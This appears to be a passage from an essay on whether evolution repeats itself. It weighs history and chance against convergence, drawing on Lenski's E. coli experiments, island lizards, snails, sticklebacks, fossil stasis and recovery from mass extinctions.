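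Adaptation is the change in average fitness across all the populations. History is measured by the differences between populations with different founders, and chance by the differences between populations with the same founder. Suppose one founder starts with a fitness of 0.7 and another with 1.1. If all their descendants end at 1.2, the average has risen by 0.3 and the effect of history has disappeared. If the first founder's descendants end at 1.0 and the second's at 1.4, the average has risen just as much, but the original difference of 0.4 remains. If three populations from one founder end at 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, the differences among them are due to chance.

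The founders differed greatly in fitness on maltose, but their descendants reached similar levels whatever their history. In contrast, history and chance both clearly affected cell size. Travisano and colleagues attribute this to a weak correlation between size and fitness. Selection favours mutations that speed growth, and any effects on size are by-products. Two populations can therefore gain equally in fitness while their cells change in size by different amounts, and if size has little effect on growth, selection does little to reduce the difference.

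However, size does matter in the glucose flasks. Grant and colleagues (2021) found in *Changes in cell size and shape during 50,000 generations* that larger size went with higher fitness over the whole period, and concluded that larger cells are beneficial there. The populations still varied substantially in size and shape. Most evolved wider cells at first but later returned to the ancestral ratio of length to width. Selection can thus push a trait in the same direction in every population without determining how far it goes.

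The maltose experiment is good evidence for a basin in fitness space, because populations approached a similar fitness from a range of starting values. But 1,000 generations is too short to show whether the populations would have stayed at that level or kept rising together. The founders were also closely related, having evolved separately for only 2,000 generations in nearly identical flasks.

Starting diversity made little lasting difference in another experiment. Izutsu and Lenski (2022), in *Experimental test of the contributions of initial variation and new mutations*, founded 72 populations, some from a single clone and others from mixtures of clones or of whole populations from the flasks. The founders differed in fitness in the new environment, and this affected the early generations. After 500 and 2,000 generations, populations from the four kinds of start did not differ in fitness.

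### The population that learned to use citrate

Lenski's flasks also contain a second possible food, citrate, with about 12 citrate molecules for every glucose molecule. *E. coli* normally cannot grow on citrate when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved a weak ability to do so, and by 33,000 its descendants used citrate so well that the number of cells in the flask rose several-fold. Although the ability is highly beneficial, none of the other eleven populations had evolved it after more than 65,000 generations, according to Blount, Lenski and Losos.

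The ability to use citrate might have come from a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time. Or it might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had accumulated, in which case later members of the population should evolve it more readily than early ones. In 2008 Blount, Borland and Lenski tested this by restarting the population from frozen clones of 16 different ages and letting it evolve again, thousands of times. They examined some 40 trillion cells, as National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution* reports, and found only a handful of citrate users. All of these came from clones frozen at generation 20,000 or later. None of the 8.4 trillion ancestral cells tested evolved the ability, according to the paper's abstract, which is reprinted in Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli*.

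Some enabling change had therefore probably arisen by generation 20,000. The 2008 paper, as quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008), concluded that this change raised the rate of mutation to citrate use but not the general mutation rate. Later work found a more complicated history.

The mutation that first made citrate use possible duplicated a stretch of DNA, which placed a copy of the gene *citT* beside a switch that is on when oxygen is present. The CitT protein brings citrate into the cell but expels a smaller molecule, such as succinate, in exchange. The cells could use only a little of the citrate until a further mutation activated another protein, DctA, which brings succinate back in.

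Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, added an active copy of *citT* to bacteria from throughout the population's history to find out when the duplication would have been useful. The added gene raised fitness by about 1% in the original ancestor, though this is near the limit of what such tests can detect. The duplication itself raised fitness by about 2% when it evolved. But the added gene was harmful in 11 of 23 strains from the generations in between, and in five of those 11 it lowered fitness by more than 20%.

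A benefit of 1% was too small to matter early on, when mutations that improved growth on glucose were spreading quickly. If a citrate user leaves 1% more offspring per generation than the ancestor and a better glucose user leaves 10% more, the citrate user's descendants will fall about 5,000-fold relative to the glucose user's in 100 generations. Mutations that spread because they helped with glucose then made the first step toward citrate use harmful. Later mutations, some of which seem to have helped the bacteria live on acetate, a waste product of glucose, made that step slightly beneficial again. By then large improvements were rare, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to acquire mutations that made them better at using citrate.

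A lineage that is less fit at one point can later prevail, as replays of another of Lenski's populations also showed. Early in the experiment, the lineage that eventually won was less fit than a competing one. When researchers restarted evolution from early clones of both, the eventual winner's lineage was more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations because of how two of its genes interacted.

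### How rare is citrate use?

In 2016 another group of microbiologists challenged this account. They selected directly for growth on citrate and obtained citrate users much sooner. They argued that the long wait in Lenski's flasks reflected the conditions there rather than a need for particular earlier mutations. They also objected to calling the change an innovation, since *E. coli* already had the necessary genes. In *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, Taylor judged the debate to be more about semantics than science. Blount and colleagues reply that isolating the other group's mutants took prolonged, intense and focused selection.

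Leon and colleagues' measurements support part of each position. The ancestor could probably have benefited from citrate use from the start, so the lack of a suitable genome was not the only obstacle, and competition over glucose mattered a great deal. A medium where citrate is the main food removes that competition. However, earlier mutations also mattered, since the same change was harmful in some strains. Direct selection therefore tests how easily bacteria evolve citrate use when it is the main way to grow, while the replays test how often they evolve it when glucose is available. Changing the food changes the basin, the set of starting states that lead to citrate use.

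The number of mutations required also depends on the strain. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* points out that *E. coli* B, which Lenski used, needs a mutation to activate DctA. K12, another common laboratory strain, does not, because succinate in its surroundings can switch the gene on.

### Ancestors separated by more than a few thousand generations

Many natural lineages have been separated for hundreds of millions of years, compared with decades for Lenski's populations. Biologists can study some effects of such long separations by inferring an extinct protein's sequence from its living descendants and then making the protein in the laboratory.

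In *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins* (2021), Xie, Pu and colleagues repeatedly evolved several reconstructed ancestors from the BCL-2 family of animal proteins, selecting them to bind particular partner proteins. Members of the family had also acquired this specificity during animal evolution. The researchers measured chance by comparing runs from the same ancestor, and contingency, in the sense of causal dependence on history, by comparing runs from different ancestors. The longer ago two ancestors separated, the less their evolution had in common. Over long historical timescales, contingency overtook chance as the main source of differences in the evolved sequences.

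Epistasis offers a simple explanation. Suppose a mutation helps a protein bind a new partner only if a certain amino acid sits next to it. Two proteins that diverged recently probably both still have that amino acid, so the mutation will help both. If they diverged long ago, one may have lost it, and would then have to evolve the binding through a different mutation or not at all. Epistasis can also block a return to an earlier state. If later mutations come to depend on the new amino acid, restoring the old one may damage the protein.

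These results concern how proteins acquired a function that the researchers had chosen. They are stronger evidence against a basin of attraction around a particular sequence than against one around a function, because they do not show that distant ancestors would fail to acquire the chosen function.

Old differences can affect fitness as well. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* describes an experiment with four natural strains of *E. coli*, whose long separation represents deep history. Researchers made three more versions of each strain by adding one of three beneficial mutations, which represent shallow history. Each of the 16 resulting types founded three populations in each of four environments, and these 192 populations evolved for 2,000 generations. Both kinds of history influenced fitness, but only the added mutations did so predictably.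 A biologist could use a mutation's effect in one strain to forecast its influence in another.

Comparisons between species support the same conclusion. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* compares two distantly related yeasts after 10,000 generations of laboratory evolution. Fitness gains shrank predictably over time, but the exact mutations were unpredictable, and selection acted on different genes in the two species.

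### Relatedness, description and population size

Blount, Lenski and Losos surveyed 51 evolution experiments on 17 species of viruses, bacteria and other organisms. They chose the experiments for variety, so the survey cannot provide an average rate of repetition. But it suggests that populations with a common founder evolve in parallel more often than populations founded by different strains or species. Adaptation erased most fitness differences between some related populations but not others. Yeast strains bred from two very different parents tended to converge, while *E. coli* strains from different host animals adapted to glucose at markedly different rates.

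Populations descended from the same founder can evolve differently. In one experiment, five initially identical populations of algae adapted to extra carbon dioxide in two very different ways.

Repetition is usually easiest to find in fitness, harder in other traits and genes, and hardest in exact mutations. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* describes a virus whose history affected its genes but not the measured traits. In *Full-length genomes evolve in parallel in a long-term evolution experiment with phage*, Bons, Chabas and colleagues (2026) followed four populations of φX174 for 412 generations and found 884 genotypes among more than 80,000 genomes. The populations had largely different sets of genotypes, but several changes evolved in parallel. The researchers imposed no selection beyond what the virus faces inside its host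 cells, so there was less reason to expect these populations to evolve alike than there was for Lenski's bacteria.

Fitness may seem more repeatable partly because it is a single number, and two populations with different genes, shapes and diets can have the same fitness. Equal fitness is therefore weaker evidence of a common destination than equal genotypes would be. The convergence in the maltose experiment is still informative because the founders differed so much in fitness.

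Population size affects how much chance influences evolution. Suppose 100 mutations are beneficial, one of them raising fitness by 10% and the rest by 2% each. In a small population, such mutations arise one at a time, and the chance that a new one spreads is roughly proportional to its benefit. The best mutation is the first to spread only about 5% of the time, and the same mutation spreads first in two populations about 1% of the time. In a population so large that all 100 mutations arise in every generation, the best one will nearly always win. Evolution should therefore be more repeatable in very large populations, at least in its early steps. Small populations of animals can still evolve in parallel if they inherit the same variants from a common source, because they do not have to wait for the right mutation to arise.

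### One basin or several

If there is a single basin, as in Beatty's bowl, history does not affect the final outcome. If ancestry still makes a difference after the populations have settled, there must be at least two basins, and ancestry determines which one a population starts in. For example, the gene with fitnesses of 1.1, 1 and 1.2 had one attractor at all A and another at all B. Causal dependence is therefore compatible with calling a population an optimizing system. It only means that populations in the same environment do not all have the same target.

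Unpredictability is a greater problem for the definition, because a population where two adaptive basins overlap does not reliably tend toward either peak. Widening the target to include any high peak sometimes solves this. It did for the simulated DHFR populations, which usually reached a high peak but seldom the same one.

Populations may differ even if there is only one basin. They may need more time to reach the target, or they may have reached a broad target whose members differ in ways that do not affect fitness.

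History can also affect which mutations are beneficial at each step without changing the outcome. If mutation B helps only after mutation A, but A nearly always comes first, nearly every population will acquire A and then B. This may be why the bacteria in *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* showed both extreme parallelism and frequent contingency, in which the benefit of one mutation depends on an earlier one.

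The number of basins for citrate use is still uncertain. The ancestor could evolve it, since one of twelve initially identical populations did. Even after the first step had become harmful, that population could still acquire other mutations that made the step beneficial again. The other populations may have similar routes. If they evolve citrate use in the next 100,000 generations, all twelve will have reached the same outcome at different times. If their mutations have closed every practical route, there are at least two basins. The replays from before generation 20,000 cannot settle this, because they ran for far less time than the original population needed.

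## Repeated evolution in nature

Laboratory experiments last decades at most. In nature, populations have repeatedly colonized similar environments, and some lineages have evolved separately for hundreds of millions of years. These natural cases involve much larger changes than laboratory experiments, but researchers seldom chose the starting points and often identified the target only after a population or lineage had reached it.

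### Flight lost twice on Aldabra

Fossil wing and leg bones are evidence that rails lost flight twice on Aldabra, where flightless rails still live. In *Repeated evolution of flightlessness in Dryolimnas rails*, Hume and Martill (2019) identified flightless birds at two fossil sites on the atoll, one from before a flood that killed all its land animals and one from after it. Hume told Gizmodo that the second colonists were losing flight within 20,000 years. Martill considered the absence of land predators and competing mammals the most important condition for the loss of flight, according to the University of Portsmouth's *The bird that came back from the dead*.

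Other rails may have followed the two groups of colonists. Live Science's *This Bird Evolved into Existence Twice* reports that large numbers of birds leave Madagascar every 50 to 100 years and fly out in all directions. If some rails still reach Aldabra and breed with the residents, they bring in genes for working wings. The population's continued flightlessness would then be evidence of persistence despite recurring disturbance, but the bones cannot show whether the birds interbred.

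### Lizards descended from single pairs

In September 2004, the storm surge from Hurricane Frances wiped out the brown anoles, a species of small lizard, on seven tiny islands in the Bahamas. The following May, Kolbe, Leal and colleagues released one male and one female on each island, picked at random from a larger, more wooded island (*Founder Effects Persist Despite Adaptive Differentiation*, 2012). Long hindlegs make an anole faster on broad surfaces, while short ones make it more agile on narrow surfaces. Average plant diameter ranged from 1.6 to 5.4 cm across the small islands, compared with 11.1 cm on the larger one.

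If selection dominated, legs should shorten on all seven islands, and leg length should come to match the thickness of each island's perches. A founder effect is the lasting influence of which individuals happened to start a population. If it dominated instead, some populations would have longer legs than the source population and others shorter, regardless of the vegetation.

Each prediction was partly right. Between 2006 and 2009, hindlegs shortened relative to body size on all seven islands, by 6.5% in males and 4% in females. This was five times the change on 12 nearby islands that already had anoles. Anoles raised on narrow surfaces also develop shorter legs, but this effect is too small to explain the change. However, the islands kept nearly the same order from longest legs to shortest, and leg length in 2009 did not match the vegetation. The lizards' initial leg lengths explained the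 differences between islands better than the current environment did.

These leftover differences are compatible with a single basin. Suppose two populations start with legs 8% and 12% longer than the best length, and selection removes half of each excess. Their legs are then 4% and 6% too long, so the order is the same but the difference between them has halved. A difference that never shrank would be evidence against a shared target. Kolbe and colleagues detected no difference between the islands in how fast legs shortened, though three years may be too short to reveal a small one. The study leaves open how long the founder effects will last.

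A population might also stop short because it lacks the right variants. One pair of lizards carries at most four variants of any gene, and the new populations had 46% fewer variants at the tested sites than their source population. Immigrants could supply more variants, since about 11% of the lizards sampled in later years appeared to have come from elsewhere.

### Snails moved from crabs to waves

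The marine snail *Littorina saxatilis* has two forms on the Swedish coast. The Crab form lives where crabs hunt and is large, with a thick shell. The Wave form lives on rocks exposed to waves and is small, with a thin shell and a wide, rounded opening. In 1988 a bloom of toxic algae killed all the Wave snails on a rock about 1 metre by 3 metres. Four years later, the biologist Kerstin Johannesson moved about 700 Crab snails to the rock.

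Garcia Castillo, Barton and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting rapid adaptation in time from adaptation in space*, used nearby Wave snails to predict that the shells would become like those of Wave snails, and that gene variants typical of Wave snails would spread further than drift and migration could explain. They made the same prediction for inversions, which are long, flipped pieces of chromosome that offspring inherit as a block.

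The shells changed as predicted within about a decade. By 2021, after about 58 generations, the snails on the rock differed little from their Wave neighbours in most of the measured traits. All 17 inversions had reached frequencies similar to those in Wave populations, and four had changed more than drift and migration could explain. But among the individual DNA letters that distinguish the two forms elsewhere, only 14% changed more than expected without selection, compared with 5% of control letters, and the team could not predict which ones.

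The rock lost its Wave snails, received a different form, and ended up with Wave snails again. This is better evidence for a basin than the rails are, because the newcomers started far from the target. The team estimated that their shells lowered their fitness on the rock by 16% to 80%, depending on the trait. The target can also be defined from the neighbours, without reference to the outcome.

Migration could produce the same result without selection if enough Wave snails arrived. The team estimated 1.6 migrants per generation. In a population of 1,000, that rate would replace about 9% of the gene pool in 58 generations, or somewhat more if the population was small at first. Migration therefore seems too weak to explain most of the change, though it probably supplied some of the variants that selection spread.

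Part of the change did not require evolution. Crab snails that grow up among waves develop shells somewhat like those of Wave snails. Biologists call this flexible growth plasticity, which differs from McShea's use of the word for the ability to reach a goal from many starting points. Flexible growth accounted for 15% to 50% of the change in most of the shell measurements, and for all of it in one. It can move a population toward a target within one generation and help it survive while gene frequencies change more slowly.

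### Sticklebacks and their shared variants

Sticklebacks show how much repeated evolution can depend on old genetic variants. In 1982, people exterminated the sticklebacks in Alaska's Loberg Lake to improve fishing. By 1988, marine sticklebacks with about 33 armour plates on each side had moved in. Fish with reduced armour made up about 16% of the population in 1991, half in 1995 and 95% in 2017. In 2009 and 2011, biologists released about 3,000 marine sticklebacks into each of two other cleared lakes. By 2017, between 20% and 30% of the fish there had few plates.

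In *Predicting future from past*, Roberts Kingman, Vyas and colleagues (2021) sequenced DNA from successive years in all three lakes and found 344 regions of the genome that had changed quickly under selection. Of these, 94% overlapped regions that already distinguish marine fish from long-established freshwater populations in the northeast Pacific. Those regions cover about a fifth of the genome, so chance would have produced a much smaller overlap.

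The freshwater variant of *Eda*, a gene that affects armour, rose from less than 1% to more than 50% within eight years in the two stocked lakes. A fish usually needs two copies to have few plates. At a frequency of 50%, about a quarter of the fish would have two copies, which fits the observed 20% to 30%.

Most of the freshwater variants are over a million years old. Freshwater fish occasionally breed with marine ones, so marine populations carry the variants at low frequencies and bring the same ones to each new lake. The lakes are good evidence that marine populations with these variants are in the basin of the low-armour state. A population without them would have to wait for new mutations, and might take much longer to reach that state or adapt in another way. Garcia Castillo and colleagues similarly point out that a species may have no existing variants suited to pollution or extreme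 heat.

### The argument from convergence

Comparisons between species cover much longer periods. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argued in 2003 that evolution is tightly constrained and that lineages repeatedly converge on similar outcomes. Birds and bats evolved wings separately, and vertebrates and octopuses evolved eyes with lenses separately. If only a few designs work, history may determine when and in which lineage a design appears, but have much less influence on whether it appears at all.

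McShea equates convergence with persistence and plasticity, because different lineages robustly arrive at the same target from different starting points. This describes plasticity well if the starting points really differ. Persistence requires more evidence, because a lineage must have gone off course and come back, and a bat's wing doesn't show whether the bat's ancestors ever did this. McShea argues that random variation must often have threatened to take the Aldabra rails off course. That is plausible, but the same is true of any population under selection, including one that would never recover from a large disturbance.

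### Anoles on four islands

Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico each have an anole that lives among twigs, with short legs, a grasping tail and a lichen-like pattern. Biologists call a recurring type like this an ecomorph. The twig anoles on different islands are not close relatives, as Yong (2013) explains in *Lookalike Lizards and the Predictability of Evolution*. This counts against the idea that each ecomorph evolved once and then spread between islands, a possibility that Losos, Jackman and colleagues raise in *Contingency and Determinism in Replicated Adaptive Radiations of Island Lizards*.

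A few pairs of similar species on different islands would prove little, because large groups produce some by chance. If two islands each have 30 species spread at random over 20 body types, about 79% of the species on one island will have a match on the other. In *Exceptional Convergence on the Macroevolutionary Landscape in Island Lizard Radiations*, Mahler, Ingram and colleagues (2013) compared whole faunas to test whether the real islands match more closely than chance would explain. They measured 100 of the 119 anole species on the islands, including species with no obvious counterpart.

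Jonathan Losos, a member of the team, describes its two tests in Anole Annals' *Replaying The Tape Of Life* (2013). In the first, the researchers matched each species with the most similar species on another island and averaged the differences. The average was much smaller than in simulations of chance evolution. In the second, they fitted a model in which each branch of the family tree moves toward an optimum, as in Lande's model of an average trait. The method adds optima only where they improve the fit, and merges the optima of different lineages if a single one fits well enough. Unrelated lineages shared optima far more often than expected by chance.

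The match between islands is incomplete. Jamaica has no grass-bush anoles, and neither Jamaica nor Puerto Rico has trunk anoles. Cuba has a group of snail-crushing anoles that resemble chameleons, and Hispaniola has one that lives in leaf litter. Neither has a counterpart elsewhere. Mahler and colleagues found that an island's area influences whether lineages reach new peaks, so an island that lacks a type may still have the corresponding peak.

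On each island, related lineages also ended up at different peaks. Much of the same set of types evolved on each island, but an early anole's descendants might become twig anoles, trunk anoles or both. The islands are therefore better evidence for a stable landscape with several peaks than for a single target that every anole lineage tends to move toward.

### Peaks fitted to random walks

A model can find an optimum where none exists. *Selection towards different adaptive optima drove the early diversification of locomotor phenotypes* applied the same kind of model to a group of South American cichlid fish. For the main measure of body form, the best fit had two optima. But the method also found an average of 2.7 optima in simulated random walks, in which no optimum pulls on the trait. The two optima in the real data could therefore have arisen by chance.

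A lineage that evolves far from its relatives by chance and stays there for a while looks much like one that has moved to a new optimum. To infer an attractor from a good fit, researchers therefore also need to know how often random walks would fit equally well. The anole result holds up under this kind of comparison.

### Whether the starting points are independent

The evolutionary biologist Dolph Schluter praised the anole study as evidence that evolution repeats itself, "at least when beginning with similar ancestral material." This qualification matters because related animals share genes and ways of developing, so the same variations may be available to all of them. They could end up alike because few variations were available, even if many other designs would have worked as well.

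The palaeontologist Gene Hunt found signs of such a bias in one genus of ostracods, small crustaceans with two-part shells. Over 40 million years, the genus tended to evolve in the directions in which individuals within a population already varied. A bias like this might create an attractor by itself, as the mutation bias in the COVID-19 virus seems to do. Attributing the result to natural selection alone would then be misleading.

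Ord and Summers (2015), in *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*, collected ten years of published reports of repeated evolution in animals. The reports became rarer as the lineages became more distantly related. If ancestry made no difference, most cases should involve distant relatives, because there are many more distant pairs than close ones. The decline with distance was strong for body form, weaker for behaviour and physiology, and weakest where lineages had evolved different structures that do the same job. Similarly, function was more repeatable than genotype in the laboratory.

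Ord and Summers conclude that Gould was generally right about long timescales, though they note exceptions. For example, bats and whales evolved high-frequency hearing for echolocation through similar genetic changes, despite being only distantly related.

The survey cannot provide a success rate because it counts published successes. Ten reports might come from twelve opportunities or from a thousand. Lineages that faced the same conditions but evolved differently are less likely to appear in a paper about repeated evolution. The anole study largely avoids this problem because it measured most of the species, whether or not they had a match. To estimate the width of a basin, biologists would similarly have to list the lineages that encountered certain conditions before checking what happened to them.

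### How similar is similar enough?

How much convergence researchers find also depends on how finely they divide organisms into types. *The existence and evolution of morphotypes in Anolis lizards* sorted 336 species from islands and the mainland into body types. When it used 8 types, 5 occurred in both places, but when it used 73, only 28 did, fewer than the 50 or so expected by chance. The strong convergence between Caribbean islands therefore does not mean that anoles everywhere evolve the same set of bodies.

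The same problem affects what the anoles imply about Gould. In a comment on Anole Annals, the biologist Kevin de Queiroz argued that Gould would have denied that the same species would evolve again, but perhaps not that the same ecomorphs would. Gould's examples of things that might never reappear included vertebrates and self-conscious intelligence, which are much narrower categories than multicellular organisms. Mahler replied that Gould had also applied the argument to later mammals and predatory birds, and would probably have predicted less matching than the anoles show. Both could be right if the target is a body type in one case and a particular species in the other.

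### Innovations that seem to have evolved once

In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij compared 23 innovations thought to be unique, including the genetic code, feathers and human language, with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. Most of the supposedly unique ones were more than half a billion years old. Vermeij suspected that many of them had evolved more than once but that the other lineages had left no recognizable trace.

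An innovation that evolved several times can look unique if the evidence of its other origins has disappeared. Suppose an innovation evolves in four lineages, and each has a 30% chance of leaving evidence that we can recognize today. If we find any evidence, there is a 54% chance that it comes from only one lineage. Evidence of older innovations has had more time to disappear, so this explanation works less well for human language, which is recent.

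A trait can also be easy to evolve and still evolve rarely. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* argues this for phototrophy, the ability to get energy from light. Phototrophy evolved twice, early in the history of life and through very different chemistry. After that, existing phototrophs may have outcompeted any new ones before the new ones could improve.

If so, the number of times phototrophy evolved does not indicate how wide its basin would be on a planet without competitors. The first origin may have made the basin smaller for other lineages, so two origins on one planet are not equivalent to two successes in many independent trials. Lenski's experiment provides a small-scale example, in which the bacterial type that replaced L could not invade a community that already contained L.

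### Which repetitions count

In a 2020 book on contingency and convergence, the philosopher Russell Powell proposed a way to separate these cases. If close relatives evolve alike because they inherited the same way of developing, their resemblance may depend on an accident in their shared past. More examples from such relatives would not show that life would take the same course without that accident. Repetition is stronger evidence against Gould's view if the lineages evolved the trait from independent starting points.

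Powell accepts much of what Gould said about animal body plans but argues that some kinds of mind are repeatable by this standard. Complex eyes and the brains that interpret what they see evolved separately in vertebrates, in arthropods, and in octopuses and their relatives. These origins were only partly independent, because the animals' common ancestors already had nerve cells and some of the genes that build eyes.

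Powell's distinction also helps measure a basin of attraction. Stickleback populations in a hundred lakes, like Lenski's twelve bacterial populations, mainly show how reliably evolution from one starting point reaches the target. Two distantly related lineages that reach the same target are better evidence of the basin's width, but if no others have been examined, they are weak evidence of reliability.

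### Staying put

An attractor must also hold a population that reaches it. In 2007, Hunt compared three descriptions of how traits changed in more than 250 fossil sequences: steady change in one direction, a random walk, and stasis, in which a trait fluctuates around a stable average. Steady change in one direction best described only about 5% of the sequences. The rest split roughly equally between random walks and stasis.

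Populations may often move toward targets even if fossils rarely show directional change, because the move can be too fast for the fossils to capture. The transplanted snails evolved most of the way from the Crab form to the Wave form in about a decade. A series of fossils taken thousands of years apart would show Crab shells in one layer and Wave shells in the next, with no intermediate forms.

Stasis over long periods is harder to explain without an attractor. If a population has 10,000 breeding animals and a trait has a heritability of 0.2, drift alone will typically move the trait's average by about 4.5 times the standard deviation among individuals in a million generations. If the average stays much closer to its starting value, something is probably holding it there, such as selection toward a stable optimum or a lack of heritable variation. Anole lizards have been diversifying on four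 islands for tens of millions of years, and their peaks are in similar positions on each island. Losos infers from this that the peaks have been stable for a long time.

The random walks are harder to reconcile with a fixed target. They may come from traits under no selection, or from populations that closely follow a wandering optimum. A population following such an optimum could recover quickly from disturbances yet never stay near any particular value.

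Biologists have also studied how selection keeps living species the same. In 2023, James Stroud and colleagues reported repeated measurements of selection in four anole species that live together. Over the whole study, each species was close to its own fitness peak, with valleys between the peaks. But within single periods, selection rarely favoured the average lizard. It varied in strength and direction, and was sometimes absent.

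Such fluctuations have no overall direction, but that alone does not keep a trait stable. If selection pushes a trait up or down one step at random, the trait will typically be about ten steps from its starting point after 100 pushes. To keep the trait near a fitness peak, selection has to push it back more often when it has moved away. The fitness peaks that Stroud and colleagues found would have this effect, but the lizards were already near their peaks, so the measurements do not show how far a population could move and still return.

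## Mass extinctions in the fossil record and in simulations

Mass extinctions are the largest natural disturbances that life has survived. In each of the five that palaeontologists usually count, a large share of the world's species died out within a geologically short time. The worst, at the end of the Permian period 252 million years ago, removed about 81% of marine genera (groups of closely related species), according to Alroy's *Dynamics of Origination and Extinction in the Marine Fossil Record*. The most recent, at the end of the Cretaceous period 66 million years ago, removed about 53% of marine genera and killed all the dinosaurs except birds.

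In most of the earlier examples, the ball in the landscape represented a single population. Here it has to represent the whole collection of species, and its position can be the number of species, the ecological roles they fill or the variety of their body forms. That position changes when species split or die out, as well as when natural selection alters them. If the ball returns to its old position after a mass extinction, selection is only one possible cause.

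### Survival under different rules

A mass extinction changes the state of the evolving system by removing lineages. It also changes the system's rules, because the climate and ocean chemistry shift and the survivors have lost many of their competitors, predators and prey.

Several disturbances can also follow one another. Recovery took longer after the end-Permian extinction than after any other. In *Subsequent biotic crises delayed marine recovery following the late Permian mass extinction*, Foster, Danise and colleagues (2017) studied rocks in northern Italy to find out why. They found that extinction rates rose at two later points within the next few million years, each time before marine life there had recovered from the previous disturbance.

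Traits that protect a group in ordinary times often make no difference in a mass extinction. *Mass extinctions and macroevolution* (Jablonski, 2005) compares bivalves that burrow in the seabed, such as cockles, with those that live on its surface, such as scallops. Over the 140 million years before the end-Cretaceous extinction, surface-living genera died out sooner, and the typical lifespans of the two groups differed by 50%. But in the end-Permian, end-Triassic and end-Cretaceous extinctions, both groups suffered about equally. Body size, local abundance and the number of species in a genus also had little effect on which genera survived the end-Cretaceous extinction.

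A wide geographic range did help a genus survive in most cases, regardless of how widely each of its species had spread. Suppose one genus has ten species, each confined to a different coast, and another has ten species all confined to one of those coasts. If a disaster spares one of the ten coasts at random, the first genus is certain to survive, while the second has a 10% chance.

The palaeontologist David Raup called this pattern "nonconstructive selectivity", meaning that survival is not random but does little to improve the adaptations that selection favours the rest of the time. Jablonski adds that new genera probably do not inherit the geographic range of the genus they came from, so the advantage can't build up from one mass extinction to the next. A lineage may still happen to have a useful adaptation. Diatoms, which are single-celled algae, may have survived the end-Cretaceous extinction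 well because they had a resting stage that evolved to cope with the seasons. But modern resting stages are not known to last more than a few years or decades, so this would have helped only if the worst conditions were brief.

It is hard to tell which trait affected survival in a mass extinction. Among bryozoans, small animals that live in colonies, those with complex colonies resisted ordinary extinction better but did worse in early mass extinctions. They also tended to have smaller geographic ranges, which may be why they did worse.

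Selection among genera during mass extinctions seems to have differed from selection at other times more in kind than in strength. *How predictable are mass extinction events?* reports that survival patterns in three mass extinctions differed from those at other times, while *A Framework For The Integrated Analysis* finds that mass extinctions were no more selective than ordinary intervals. A lineage close to its fitness peak before a mass extinction was therefore not especially likely to survive it.

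### How quickly numbers return

The palaeontologist Jack Sepkoski catalogued when marine families and genera first and last appeared as fossils. He proposed that the number of families and genera grows along an S-shaped curve toward a limit, because competition slows the origin of new species or speeds up extinction as the seas fill. After a mass extinction, the number should climb back toward that limit.

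*Explanation for Delayed Recovery after Mass Extinction Events* recounts that James Kirchner and Anne Weil analysed Sepkoski's catalogue in 2000 and found that the origination of new groups peaked about 10 million years after extinctions did. According to a news release from the US National Science Foundation, recovery took about this long on average whether an extinction had removed most species or far fewer. One explanation is that species create opportunities for each other, so life has to rebuild ecological niches before new species can fill them. The University of Texas at Austin's *Evolution imposes speed limit on recovery after mass extinctions* (2019) also attributes the slow recovery to evolution and not only to a harsh environment.

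Alroy disputes the delay. If life had to rebuild its niches, recovery should begin more slowly after larger extinctions, because they destroy more. But in Alroy's data, only the largest extinctions seemed to boost the origin of new genera, and they did so in the next interval. Gaps in the fossil record could also create a false delay, because a genus that appeared just after an extinction may have left no known fossils until millions of years later. Lu, Yogo and Marshall (2006), in *Phanerozoic marine biodiversity dynamics*, corrected for such gaps and found that the response usually began at once, at least on a scale of about five million years.

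A recovery can begin immediately and still take a long time to finish. Alroy predicts that after a loss as large as the end-Permian one, the number of genera would still be 20% below normal 40 million years later. Some real recoveries were faster. For example, recovery from the end-Cretaceous extinction seems to have finished within 11 million years.

Recovery also varied by place. *Resilience of marine invertebrate communities during the early Cenozoic hyperthermals* reports that the number of mollusc genera in its samples recovered within about 700,000 years of the end-Cretaceous extinction. By contrast, *Rebuilding Biodiversity of Patagonian Marine Molluscs after the End-Cretaceous Mass Extinction* (Aberhan and Kiessling, 2014) reports fewer genera at each site throughout the following geological age than in the last age of the Cretaceous.

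Alroy's main evidence for a limit comes from the whole fossil record, not only the mass extinctions. He divided the record into 48 intervals of about 11 million years and removed the long-term trends. When there were many genera in one interval, a larger share of them tended to die out in the next. In a typical interval, about 32% of genera disappear. With half the normal number of genera, Alroy's fitted line predicts a loss of only about 12%, and with a tenth of the normal number, 1.4%. High extinction in one interval also tended to be followed by high origination in the next.

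These relationships would pull the number of genera back from either side, so it has something like an attractor. But they constrain it only loosely, because both correlations are moderate and leave much of the variation unexplained. The correlations also weaken considerably if the long-term trends are not removed. Alroy concludes that the equilibrium moves over time, much like the moving optimum that a trait may follow.

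### Rebounds that need no selection

The number of species has often risen quickly after mass extinctions. McShea asked how fast, how numerous and how similar these rebounds must be before we can rule out chance. McShea left the question open, and the answer depends on what we mean by chance.

If the number of species changed at random and was as likely to fall as to rise after each mass extinction, it would rise after all five only about 3% of the time. Five rebounds are therefore some evidence against purely random change, but two biases can make rebounds look more common or larger than they were. One is that rocks from some intervals contain few well-preserved fossils, so the number of species seems to fall in those intervals and recover in later ones with better fossils.

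The other bias comes from studying only survivors. Suppose an extinction leaves 600 groups of one species each, and each species splits in two once every two million years on average and dies out equally often. Ten million years later, about 100 groups remain, with an average of six species each. The total is still about 600, but a study of only the surviving groups would show a sixfold rebound. If a milder extinction had left 60 groups of ten species each, about 50 would remain, with an average of only 12 species each. *History is written by the victors* describes this effect in a model with constant rates, where surviving groups seem to surge after an extinction, and more so after a larger one, but the surge only partly makes up for the lost species.

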